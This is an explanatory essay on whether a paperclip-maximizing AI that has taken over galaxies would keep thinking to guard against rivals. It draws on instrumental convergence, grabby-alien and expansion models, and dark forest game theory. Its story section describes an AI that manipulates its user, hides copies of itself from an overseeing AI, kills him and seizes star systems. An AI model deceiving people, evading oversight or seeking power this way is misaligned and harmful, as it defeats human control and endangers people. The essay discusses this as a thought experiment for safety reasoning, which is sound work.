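# Would rival civilizations keep a single-goal AI thinking?

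## What is the argument that rivals would keep a single-goal AI thinking?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Writers on AI safety use it to show how a harmless-sounding instruction could end in disaster if a system far more capable than people pursued it without limit. Such a machine might take control of the Earth, turn everything on it into paperclips, including people, and then go on to other stars. More generally, a *maximizer* is an agent that chooses whatever it expects to yield the most of one thing, which could just as well be diamonds. Saying that a maximizer "wants" paperclips means only that its choices tend toward making more of them, whether or not it feels anything.

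Most writing on the paperclip maximizer is about what would happen to humanity. A smaller debate is about what would happen after humanity had lost. If a maximizer spread across a great many galaxies, would those galaxies contain any intelligence, or only paperclips and the machines that make them?

Some people care whether a single-goal AI would keep thinking because they value intelligence itself. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, has described the spread of intelligence through lifeless matter as the destiny of the universe. On such a view, a future that was catastrophic for humans could still have some worth if something in it kept thinking. Others ask only that such a future be interesting. Both groups have reason to expect to be disappointed, because thinking takes matter and energy that a paperclip maximizer could use to make paperclips. Once it knows how to make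 them well, it has an obvious reason to stop thinking and use everything for production.

According to the argument from rivals, a maximizer could never safely stop thinking. It may have *rivals*, meaning other agents, alien or artificial, that could take or destroy resources it wants. If it turned its last computer into wire, it would lose the wire to the first rival that arrived. So it would keep watching, planning, arming and doing research for as long as rivals existed or might exist. *Vigilance* here means all of that activity. If the argument is right, a universe of paperclips would contain intelligence throughout, or at least at its edges.

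### Why a paperclip machine would want to be clever

The argument depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. An agent wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it serves a terminal one. The paperclip maximizer has one terminal goal and many instrumental ones, such as acquiring ore and energy, building factories and spacecraft, and surviving. Intelligence is also instrumental for the machine, so it will devote resources to thinking for exactly as long as doing so helps it make more paperclips.

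Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will often want the same means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an explainer from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, introduces it with a traveler who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The traveler doesn't know whether the structure makes cars, computers or something else, but concludes at once that somebody built it, because moving energy efficiently is useful for many purposes, and superconductors play no role in geological processes.

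A little probability theory makes the inference exact. The chance that builders with an unknown goal would lay such cables is an average over all the goals they might have:

P(cables | builders) = Σ P(goal) × P(cables | goal)

The sum is large because hundreds of goals call for cables; it would be tiny if only one strange goal did. The chance that a natural process would produce cables is close to zero, so the traveler can infer that there were builders without knowing their goal. The same reasoning in reverse lets a person on Earth predict something about a maximizer without knowing what it maximizes. If most goals call for energy, matter and security, a machine with a blindly picked goal will probably seek them.

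*Instrumental convergence* compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips, and finds that their strategies are likely to overlap early on, for example in how they transport energy. Their strategies diverge later, because one has to make diamonds and the other paperclips. If intelligence is an early means, like a power grid, then convergence predicts a burst of engineering followed by a very long stretch of production. For intelligence to last, some problem must remain unsolved after the engineering is finished, and competition with rivals is the leading candidate.

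Philosophers also dispute the thesis itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defenses and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the usual conclusion that artificial agents would seek power and disempower humanity in the process. This criticism applies less to the argument from rivals than to the usual argument, because the argument from rivals starts with a maximizer that has already acquired galaxies and is about what it would do to keep them. But it still infers that the agent would do something from the fact that doing it would help with the goal. That inference can fail, because something that helps with a goal can also have drawbacks that outweigh the help.

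### The premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Rivals exist, or the maximizer cannot rule them out.
2. They can reach its territory.
3. Once there, they can take or destroy something that it wants.
4. Stopping them requires flexible thought, the kind that copes with situations nobody foresaw.
5. Nothing cheaper will do. Fixed defenses, stored plans, a settlement with the rival or plain acceptance of the loss would each leave the maximizer with fewer paperclips than thinking would.

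If all five premises hold, a competent maximizer maintains *standing cognition*, meaning flexible thinking that it keeps running, as opposed to stored plans and machinery that follows a fixed routine. Later sections test each premise.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Someone who finds every premise plausible should therefore still be quite unsure of the conclusion.

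The second feature helps the argument. Premise 1 requires only that rivals *might* exist. A maximizer weighs expected gains and losses, so it can have good reason to guard against rivals that probably don't exist, just as a householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. The argument can therefore hold even in a universe with no rivals, at least until the maximizer is sure there are none. But the mere possibility of rivals doesn't support premises 4 and 5. If machinery that doesn't think can stop rivals just as well, the maximizer has no reason to keep thinking, even if an attack is certain.

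### How its defenders make the case

In the fullest version of the argument, someone gives a machine its goal when nobody, including the machine, knows much about the universe. A competent agent takes its own ignorance into account and prepares to revise its plans. The argument draws on the example of animals. Instinct serves an animal well while its surroundings stay roughly the same, but fails when a new kind of ice age arrives. Surprises on that scale come every few thousand years, so evolution has favored some animals that can work out what to do. A maximizer with billions of years ahead of it should expect many more surprises, some from nature and some from competitors. Paperclips can't respond to them, and a narrow intelligence that understood only how to make paperclips probably couldn't either. The maximizer must therefore develop general intelligence and spread it along with the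 paperclips, because instructions from a distant headquarters, limited by the speed of light, would arrive too late.

This reasoning suggests that a single-goal AI would tend to prepare for threats, but not how much it would prepare. Its defenders concede that the share of matter the AI would use for minds rather than paperclips depends on how often threats arise that demand a fast and original response. They also restrict the claim to competent maximizers. A machine whose makers had botched its goal, so that it ignored unlikely dangers, might never prepare for them, though it could still do enormous harm before one occurred.

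*Prediction*, an essay on what an AI beyond human control would do with the Earth, makes a bolder claim. Its example is a machine that tries to make as many "squiggles" as possible, another stand-in for a worthless product. The essay argues that the machine would do better to spend its resources on its own intelligence first than to build squiggle factories at once. It wants nearly all the matter it can reach, and perhaps a way past the light barrier or a means of creating new universes, and it has to outwit anyone who might interfere. Because it can never be completely certain that no other superintelligence exists somewhere, it would keep improving itself until further improvement would lower its chance of making the most squiggles in the time left. That point might be millions or even billions of years away, and until then the Earth would be a giant computer, possibly with no squiggles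 at all.

The weak point is the appeal to certainty. A maximizer can stop preparing while still uncertain, once the next unit of preparation would use more resources than it saves. If the chance of a rival that could take everything has fallen to one in a billion, and more thinking would remove the danger completely, that thinking is worth at most a billionth of the maximizer's output. Uncertainty keeps the value of more thinking above zero but doesn't keep it large. A billionth of a very large domain is still a lot, though, and a maximizer that held a billion galaxies could justify using up to a whole galaxy on this one remote danger.

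Another objection, from a reader in the discussion beneath *Prediction*, was that intelligence has limits to its usefulness. No amount of it will beat a human chess master from a position with a big enough handicap. An AI with a simple goal might soon learn everything relevant to that goal and then just follow a routine. The reply in the essay's defense was that a possible rival changes this, because there is no fixed set of things to learn for a contest with another mind. This is the essay's best support for the argument from rivals, but it assumes that more intelligence keeps giving an advantage, which the chess example was meant to cast doubt on. The same reader warned that more computing hardware means more chance of some part malfunctioning and turning on the rest, so the systems a maximizer keeps for its defense might become its rivals.

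Another reader asked about impatience. If the machine values a squiggle today above a squiggle next year, it may refuse to wait. The reply was that the visible universe holds so much more matter than the Earth that even a steep discount would justify a long delay. The ordinary matter in the visible universe outweighs the Earth by a factor of roughly 10^28. A machine that discounts the future at 1 percent a year would wait no more than about 6,500 years for a prize 10^28 times larger, because by then the discount cancels that factor. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Modest impatience therefore does defeat the claim about billions of years of preparation, but it also defeats the scenario, because a machine that impatient would see no point in crossing to other galaxies. Any maximizer that has spread across the universe must be extremely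 patient, so it has reason to care about threats that are a billion years off.

*Prediction* also argues that a world with several competing AIs is unstable, because whichever gains a lead in computing power will use it to outsmart the others and absorb what they have, until only one is left. This claim fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay because, if it is right, nearby rivals are temporary and the case for lasting vigilance depends entirely on rivals from far away.

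### The argument as a story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, has long argued that a future shaped by nearly any goal other than human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. A short story that circulated among readers of alignment forums challenges this view. Its writer did not want anyone to build a maximizer, and wanted only to make the best case for the limited claim that any superintelligent AI will do if all one asks is that it be interesting.

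The story opens in 2051 in a solar system looked after by D, a benevolent AI that is careful to respect human freedom. A recluse who lives inside a comet wants a paperclip and types a short program instructing an AI to make some. He leaves out the line that would give it human values. The new AI, A, sees that D would stop it, so it persuades the man to emigrate and hides pieces of itself in the memory of the game character he is in love with. More than forty years later, out of D's reach, A reassembles itself, kills him and begins to take over star systems.

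A and D then go to war. Neither can easily dislodge the other from a system it holds, because moving forces across interstellar space is so hard. A slowly gains the upper hand, but it can never declare victory as long as one of D's self-copying probes survives somewhere, so it has to fight for the rest of its existence. Most of A's own probes can be far less intelligent than A as a whole, because making paperclips is easy. But they can't be much less intelligent than a human, because they may meet D's forces, unknown aliens or odd stars with no one near enough to consult. The probes come to differ from one another, and disputes over the best probe design turn into something like religious wars. Some probes explore, some fight, and others herd the clouds of finished paperclips to stop them collapsing under their own gravity. After an immense wait, the last probes take one another apart for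 wire.

A story can show at most that its premises are consistent, and here the writer chose them. D's head start lets it flee forever and so keep A on its guard. The writer later called this a cheat and said the outcome really depends on how common intelligent life is elsewhere. Some of the story's details even count against its moral, since the great majority of the probes are makers, and the probe the story follows spends most of its life coasting between galaxies without thinking.

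### What kind of thinking, and how much of it

Vigilance involves strategic, military and scientific work, which may not all last equally long. Strategic work means identifying rivals, working out what they want and how they will react, and deciding whether to threaten them or bargain with them. It has no natural end while a rival can still change its behavior. Military work means building and controlling sensors, weapons and fortifications. Much of this may need very little thought once the systems are designed; a minefield, for example, works without any thinking. Scientific work means trying to find the decisive weapon, or the defense against it, before anyone else does. This could be the most demanding thinking a maximizer ever does, but it could also finish if nature allows only so many useful inventions. One objector to the whole argument says a maximizer would need few scientists,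 could run them as subroutines, and would delete them once it had learned what it needed from them.

The debate also tends to treat four questions as one: whether any thinking persists, how much persists (both in absolute terms and as a share of the maximizer's resources), how long it lasts, and what it is like. Answering yes to the first doesn't answer the others. If each galaxy held a single active, flexible sentry computer among a hundred billion stars' worth of paperclips, thinking would persist, but a person who hoped for a universe alive with intelligence would be bitterly disappointed. A maximizer might instead devote everything it has to thought for a million years and then switch to fixed machinery. That would be far more thinking than humanity has ever done, but it would last less than a millionth of the trillions of years that the smallest stars burn.

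The fourth question has drawn the most resistance. Even if clever minds guard the paperclips, they might have no experiences at all, and so solve intricate problems without enjoying it. For people who love science because of how discovery feels, a universe of unfeeling scientists would lack what they value. Or the guards' experiences might be bad. A designer who cares only about paperclips would make its guards anxious if anxious guards kept better watch, and would torment them if torment raised output. One critic of the argument thought it fairly likely that complex thought brings something like consciousness, but still preferred an empty universe to one full of worried guards.

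Defenders answer by pointing to human beings. Evolution selects only for the copying of genes, yet it produced creatures who feel, play and matter to one another. If experience evolved because it helps an organism make good decisions, then other capable minds should have it too, whatever goal they serve. The comparison shows that an indifferent process can produce minds worth caring about, but it is weaker evidence that a maximizer would produce them. Evolution worked by small changes to existing organisms and could not remove a feeling just because a more efficient mechanism would have done the same job. A maximizer designs its guards from scratch and has good reason to look for the more efficient mechanism. Whether one exists depends on what consciousness is and what it does for the creatures that have it, and there is no agreed theory of either.

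## How likely is such an AI to meet rivals, and when?

The argument from rivals starts from the premises that other agents exist, or at least that the maximizer can't rule them out, and that they can reach its territory. Nobody has detected a civilization beyond Earth, so estimates of their number must rest on indirect evidence. One well-known estimate for expanding civilizations uses just three pieces of evidence: the history of life on Earth, today's date, and a sky with no sign of engineering.

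*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilization *grabby* if it expands fast, lasts long, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents other civilizations from arising there. A paperclip maximizer that had left the Earth would be grabby, and so would most of the rivals it had reason to fear. All other civilizations are *quiet*. They may be much more common, but one that never leaves its home planet is no threat to a machine that holds a thousand galaxies.

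### Hard steps

The model builds on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Lifeless matter has to pass through several stages, such as the first living cell and the first complex cell, before it becomes a civilization. Carter supposed that some of these stages are *hard steps*, which on a typical planet would take far longer than the planet stays habitable, so most planets never get through them. The model depends on how a planet's chance of getting through them grows with time.

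For a single hard step, a planet that has had twice as long has had about twice the chance. If two hard steps must happen in order, the chance grows as the square of the time. For n steps it is

P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where a₁ is the average time that step 1 would take if the planet lasted forever, and so on for the others. The formula holds as long as P is small. Making a step harder makes advanced life rarer everywhere, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve, which depends only on the number of steps.

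Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. Any one cell is very unlikely to acquire them all in a person's lifetime, yet about 40 percent of people develop cancer, because a body has some 30 trillion cells.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the timing of hard steps. On the few planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left after the last step averages one more interval of the same length. The Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years long, so the average interval should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for it, which gives an n of 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable,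 which gives an n of 12.5. Because these estimates differ by a factor of three, the researchers use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

### Why humanity looks early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, and red dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest stars, last up to two thousand times as long. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has 10⁶, or a million, times the chance of producing a civilization. So if the planets of dim stars can support advanced life at all, nearly all advanced life should appear in the very distant future.

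Hanson and colleagues calculated where today falls among all the dates at which advanced life would ever appear. They varied the number of hard steps, the history of star formation and how much more likely life is around brighter stars. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls within the earliest 1 percent of those dates under almost every combination they tried. This means that either humanity appeared unusually early by chance or the calculation is wrong in some way.

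They propose that the calculation wrongly treats each civilization's appearance as independent of the others. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no newcomer can arise in an untouched region, so there is a deadline for appearing. Any civilization that sees an apparently empty sky, as humans do, must have appeared before that deadline. Humans look extremely early compared with all the civilizations that would have appeared if the universe had stayed empty, but fairly typical of those that appeared before the deadline.

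### Three numbers and where they come from

The model has three parameters. The power n comes from the Earth's history, as above. The rate constant k sets how common grabby civilizations are. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by date t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, but none can arise there once another civilization's front has passed through. The third parameter, s, is the speed at which all grabby civilizations expand.

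Hanson and colleagues use today's date to set k. They treat it as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, because humanity has some chance of becoming one within the next ten million years. Their reasoning doesn't require that humanity ever does. They compare this to a person on a strange planet who judges from how things bounce that they could jump 1.3 meters high there instead of the usual half meter. That is good evidence of weak gravity even if the person never jumps.

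We can infer that the expansion speed, s, is high because we see no expanding civilizations in the sky. Suppose a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. Its first light reaches us after a billion years. If its front moves at a third of light speed, it arrives after three billion years, so for two billion years we would see a growing patch of altered galaxies, far larger in the sky than the full Moon. At 90 percent of light speed, the front arrives after about 1.1 billion years, so we could see it coming for only about 110 million years.

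Comparing volumes leads to the same point. Of all the places where a civilization could have begun at a given date and be visible to us by now, the fraction from which its front would also have reached us is (s/c)³, where s is the front's speed and c is the speed of light. That is about 4 percent if fronts move at a third of light speed and 73 percent if they move at nine tenths. No civilization can have started where its front would have reached us by now, because we are still here. If fronts are fast, most of the civilizations we might have seen would have prevented us from existing, so we should expect an empty sky, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if fronts are slow.

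Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Even half is slightly hard to reconcile with our not seeing any, because in their simulation at that speed with n = 6, more than three quarters of new grabby civilizations could already see another's territory when they began.

With all three parameters set, the model gives about one grabby civilization per million galaxies. Such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If people or machines from Earth started expanding, they would meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

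The estimate of one grabby civilization per million galaxies is equivalent to one per thousand galaxies with as many stars as the Milky Way. The million includes very small galaxies, and the average one has only about 100 million stars, a thousandth as many as the Milky Way.

### How speed and spacing change the meeting time

A simplified example explains the figure of about a billion years. The model assumes about 70 million galaxies in each cube of space a billion parsecs (3.26 billion light-years) on a side. With one grabby civilization per million galaxies, that cube holds 70 of them, which puts neighbors about 800 million light-years apart. If two neighbors start at the same moment and expand toward each other at half light speed, each covers 400 million light-years and they meet after 800 million years. The table varies the speed, the distance and the head start, again ignoring the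 expansion of space.

| Speed of each front | Distance between origins (light-years) | Neighbor's head start | Wait until the fronts meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half light speed | 800 million | None | 800 million years |
| Half light speed | 800 million | 400 million years | 600 million years |
| Quarter light speed | 800 million | None | 1.6 billion years |
| Quarter light speed | 400 million | None | 800 million years |

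The last two rows show that halving the speed at which civilizations expand leaves the meeting time unchanged. If the distance between civilizations were known, halving the speed would double the wait. But nobody has measured that distance, and the model's estimate of it is based on today's date, which indicates roughly how fast space is filling up. Slower civilizations could fill space on that schedule only if there were more of them, so halving the speed also halves the distance between them and puts eight times as many in the same volume.

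Civilizations meet sooner when the power n is higher. They also begin closer together in time, and each ends up with fewer galaxies. In the simulation at half the speed of light with n = 6, the middle half of the meeting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. In another, at three quarters of the speed of light with n = 12, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

### Expanders without hard steps

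The physicist S. Jay Olson had worked on expanding civilizations before the grabby model appeared, beginning with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, used a formula that cosmologists had devised for bubbles forming in the early universe:

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

Here g(t) is the share of space still empty at date t, f(t′) is the rate at which expanders appear per unit of volume at an earlier date t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that an expander that appeared at t′ has filled by t. The integral adds up the filled volumes as if none overlapped, and the exponential corrects for the overlaps. For example, when the filled volumes add up to the whole of space, 37 percent of it is still empty.

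Olson left out hard steps. In the basic version of his model, civilizations appear on Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years after the planets form, which excludes any that might appear much later around red dwarfs. Without any expanders, civilizations would then arrive at an average date of 14.9 billion years, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion, so humanity's date is unremarkable and expanders aren't needed to explain it. Olson assumes expansion and asks how rare expanders must be if humanity has arrived at an average time, or somewhat late, among civilizations that began in untouched galaxies.

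Over 81 combinations of assumptions, Olson found that expanders must be very rare. A typical rate would be about one new expander every billion years in a sphere 5 billion light-years in radius, which holds perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. If humanity arrived at an average time and expanders travel at half light speed, the expected number visible from Earth is 0.24, even with a perfect telescope. The expected number is 0.013 at nine tenths of light speed and 35 at one tenth. Olson therefore reached the same explanation of the empty sky from different assumptions about the origin of life. Olson also noted that the results fit a universe with no expanders.

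*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) simplifies the problem further. In 1975 and 1980, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that nobody else in our galaxy has ever launched self-copying probes, because they would have reached us long ago. Kipping, an astronomer, extends the argument to the whole universe with three parameters: how often a galaxy launches a wave of probes (or anything else that spreads and makes galaxies uninhabitable), how fast the wave travels, and the earliest possible launch date. If launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and waves travel at a tenth of light speed, one galaxy in a million launching a wave is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough.

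For a given speed and starting date, the filled share is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k is a constant unrelated to the grabby model's k. Going from half full to 99.9 percent full therefore takes only a tenfold increase in the launch rate. Since plausible launch rates span many powers of ten, a half-full universe seems to require a finely balanced rate. A much lower rate would leave the universe almost empty, and a much higher one would leave no room for anyone like us.

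At the same expansion speed, Kipping's model needs only about a thousandth as many civilizations as the grabby model to fill a comparable share of space, because its civilizations tend to be older. Kipping's launches happen at a steady rate, so the oldest waves have been spreading for more than nine billion years. In the grabby model the rate rises steeply. With n = 6, half of all the civilizations that could have started by now would have started in the last 1.5 billion years, and few have had time to take much space. A maximizer would therefore have many rivals not much older than itself in the grabby model, but a few vast ones, possibly billions of years ahead of it, in Kipping's.

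### Expansion that nobody can see

All these models assume that expansion changes the sky or the habitability of planets. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that it might not. A civilization whose machines could build, repair and launch other machines far from home would have good reason to send at least a few probes to other stars, if only as a backup. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of light speed carries about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar collectors in space gathers in a few hours. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. But they would be small, dormant most of the time and under strict limits on copying themselves, so astronomers would have little chance of seeing them from a distance.

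If that is how civilizations expand, an empty sky is much weaker evidence that nobody has expanded nearby, and the estimate of s loses its support. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which grabby territory differs only subtly from wild space. Speeds could then be lower, and astronomers should look for long circular arcs in the sky where one civilization's space ends.

Ivliev thinks an old civilization within reach would have left quiet probes in the solar system, because they would take so few resources and be so useful. Nobody has found any, which suggests to him that there was no such civilization. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, reject inferences of this kind. They calculate that a civilization traveling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, but point out that people have barely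 begun to search for what it might have left behind, and a dead machine the size of a suitcase on an asteroid would be very easy to miss.

Quiet expansion can't explain why humanity is early, as loud expansion does in the grabby model, because probes that leave young planets alone set no deadline for new civilizations to appear. But a single-goal AI could encounter quiet probes much sooner. It might wait a billion years to meet a grabby civilization, but it could come across another civilization's dormant probes in its own galaxy within its first hundred thousand years.

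### Is humanity early at all?

The case for grabby civilizations depends on a puzzle that may not exist if advanced life can arise only near stars like the Sun, and not near dim ones such as red dwarfs. Planets of red dwarfs have well-known problems: many keep one side permanently toward their star, flares hit them, and they may lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems would rule out life only if it had to develop much as it did on Earth. For example, many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where most of these problems would hardly matter.

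They also point out that humanity still looks somewhat early even if the dimmest stars are excluded. With n = 6 and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity falls within about the earliest 11 percent of civilizations. But one civilization in ten has to be in the earliest tenth, so this position is too ordinary to suggest a universe full of expanding aliens. The strong version of the puzzle requires both long-lived habitable planets and several hard steps.

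The hard steps are in dispute too. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges them forcefully, which is partly why Kipping prefers a simpler model. Researchers have never agreed on a list of the steps, and one proposal from 1986 has ten. A stage may also have taken a long time on Earth because it had to wait for a slow change in the environment, such as a rise in oxygen, and not because it was improbable. Such delays shorten the time available for hard steps and lower the estimate of n. If n is low enough, humanity is no longer early.

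Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding ourselves at so early a date is 1 percent if dim stars are habitable and nobody sets a deadline, 30 percent if dim stars are barren, and 50 percent if grabby civilizations set a deadline. Someone who first thought the three equally likely should now assign them probabilities of about 1, 37 and 62 percent. Our early date nearly rules out a universe that stays open to newcomers for trillions of years, but it only slightly favors a deadline over barren dim stars. Someone who first thought barren dim stars three times as likely as a deadline should still think them nearly twice as likely.

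### Are we a typical sample?

Both Olson and the grabby model treat humanity as a typical member of some group, and the choice of group could affect the result. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that this choice makes no difference to the substantive conclusions, as long as the group is large enough. In their example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of countries. Her birth there is slight evidence that Wales has a large population. If she initially considered every split of people between Wales and the United States equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. By the same reasoning, our position near a yellow star is evidence against the idea that red dwarfs host the great majority of observers, but it doesn't show whether most red-dwarf life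 lies in the future.

This supports using our position as evidence, but it also shows how weak the evidence is. We have one data point, and Alice would be wrong about Wales.

The philosopher Walter Barta uses typicality against the grabby model in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023). He argues that if grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should live in one. The model starts from the premise that if red dwarfs had many observers, we would probably be among them. The same reasoning implies that we would probably live in a grabby civilization if many observers did, but we don't.

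The obvious reply is that the model compares only civilizations at the moment they begin, which leaves out everyone born later in a grabby territory. Barta answers that if we can leave out grabby observers because we know we aren't among them, we can leave out red-dwarf observers on the same grounds, and then the original puzzle disappears. The method that Brewer and colleagues use helps to locate the trouble. It splits the share of observers who are like us into two factors:

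share like us = (share who live where their own kind evolved) × (share of those who live near a yellow star)

A deadline raises the second factor by removing the late red-dwarf civilizations. But if grabby territories contain huge numbers of observers, the first factor becomes tiny. Using a larger group doesn't help, because it includes the grabby observers.

The objection would count just as much against humans ever filling the galaxy with their descendants. That makes it a relative of the Doomsday argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that there won't be vastly more people after us. Philosophers still disagree about that argument. Anyone who rejects that kind of reasoning can reject Barta's conclusion too, but then has to explain why inferring a deadline from our early date is any better.

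Another way out is that grabby territories contain hardly any observers, because automatic machinery does the expanding. Barta finds this hard to believe, since even a tiny population per galaxy would add up to an enormous one. But it is easy to believe of single-goal machines, since a galaxy of paperclips with one sentry computer has next to no observers. So if Barta's reasoning is right and grabby civilizations exist, that is some evidence that their territories are mostly mindless, which is the opposite of what the argument from rivals is meant to show. This evidence depends on the reasoning from typicality, and it bears more directly on experience than on cognition, because guards that think without experiencing anything might not count as observers.

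Another way of reasoning about observers favors rivals, because it gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers like us. Kipping assumes that such observers become more common in proportion to the launch rate λ, while the untouched space they need shrinks as e^(−kλ). Their number is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when the universe is 63 percent full. On this view, observers like us should expect to find themselves in the delicate balance. Kipping stresses that there is no definitive theory of this kind of reasoning, and other versions give somewhat different answers.

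Kipping and Lewis (2024) also argue, in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, that a universe nearly full everywhere except around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, the working assumption that our region is much like any other. But newcomers can arise only in the unfilled gaps, so our being in one is not a serious objection. Kipping and Lewis add that surveys of distant galaxies could in principle test whether the rest of the universe is nearly full.

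### Does anyone expand?

A further assumption is that civilizations expand. Hanson and colleagues argue that motives hardly matter, because among species, cultures and organizations on Earth, the ones that spread into new territory have repeatedly come to outnumber those that didn't. The same selection could work on a civilization's descendants even if most of them preferred to stay at home. Olson argues that a civilization already using the energy of a whole galaxy (a K3 civilization) has the means to go further and has shown that it doesn't object to growth. Olson says the conclusions hold if about one in ten such civilizations keeps expanding, but would need revision if only one in a thousand did.

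Both models also assume that all civilizations expand at the same speed. Olson expects the results would differ substantially if a few fast civilizations shared the universe with many slow ones.

### What this implies for an AI from Earth

If a single-goal AI leaves Earth this century and the grabby model is about right, the AI will meet no other grabby civilization for at least several hundred million years, and perhaps for two billion. It will probably find no quiet civilizations in the Milky Way either. According to Hanson and colleagues, quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other to have existed in our galaxy before now. Eventually the AI will have neighbors on every side and a territory of perhaps a million galaxies, which it can expand only by taking territory from them.

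The AI would also have started early. In the simulation where civilizations expand at half the speed of light, three quarters of grabby civilizations begin more than 15.2 billion years after the Big Bang, or at least 1.4 billion years from now. Early starters tend to get the largest territories, and late ones fill the gaps between them. Many of the AI's eventual neighbors would therefore not exist yet when it set out, and it would prevent some others from ever arising by taking their planets first.

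If the model is wrong, the AI's chance of meeting rivals depends on why. If dim stars are barren and expanders are as rare as Olson's figures suggest, its nearest rival could be billions of light-years away, and the expansion of space might keep them from ever meeting. Some researchers think it plausible that nobody else exists in the observable universe. Even so, an AI that set out knowing only what astronomers know today couldn't rule rivals out, which is enough for the argument's first premise.

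The model does not specify what the rivals would want. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilizations that meet would fight over territory or keep peaceful borders. In their simulations, each civilization stops expanding where it meets another, a rule they chose so they could draw the results and count each civilization's galaxies.

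## Would distant civilizations hide and strike first?

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest at night full of armed hunters. Each hunter is a civilization that keeps quiet so that nobody will find it, and shoots anyone it finds. Some researchers discuss this *dark forest* hypothesis as one possible reason why astronomers see no other civilizations. If it is right, a maximizer would have enemies that it couldn't see and that would attack without warning, which looks like a strong reason to stay alert.

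### From four premises to a silent universe

The argument has four premises. The novel presents the first two as axioms and calls the other two the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion.

1. Survival is a civilization's primary need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. No civilization can verify another's intentions. Friendly and hostile ones can send identical messages, and a reply may take centuries.
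4. Technology can leap ahead, so a weak civilization may overtake a strong one in less time than a message takes to cross between them.

A civilization that notices another can't tell whether the other is dangerous. Even if the other is harmless now, it may be deadly by the time anyone can check. The other civilization faces the same problem and may attack out of fear, even if it would have preferred peace. No benefit from trade or friendship makes up for extinction. The safe course for a civilization is therefore to destroy any other it finds and to stay hidden, since everyone else has the same reason to attack.

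*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) rebuilds this argument as a game and checks the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It shows that the two axioms are too weak on their own. Civilizations that put survival first in a finite universe could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if some outside power enforced treaties, if defense were much easier than attack, or if they dealt with each other often enough to punish aggression. Ou's formal derivation relies only on fear and doesn't use the premise that matter is finite. For a maximizer, though, that premise may be the most important of the four, because a paperclip maximizer wants all the matter it can get, while a civilization that only wants to survive might never need its neighbor's planets.

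### When striking is the safer choice

In Ou's game, two civilizations, A and B, have located each other, and each can strike or wait. A strike succeeds with probability q. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. The table gives A's chance of being destroyed for two values of q, ignoring the resources a strike uses.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | A's choice | If B would wait | If B would strike |
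|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wait | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | Strike | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | Wait | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | Strike | 21% | 21% |

Striking is equally risky for A whether B planned to wait or strike, because A fires first in the model. If weapons hit 90 percent of the time, A dies only if its shot misses and B's return shot hits, a 9 percent chance. A does best to wait if B will wait, and to strike first if B will strike. Peace and war are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

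If A thinks B will strike with probability r, waiting carries a risk of rq and striking a risk of (1 − q)q. Striking is safer when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

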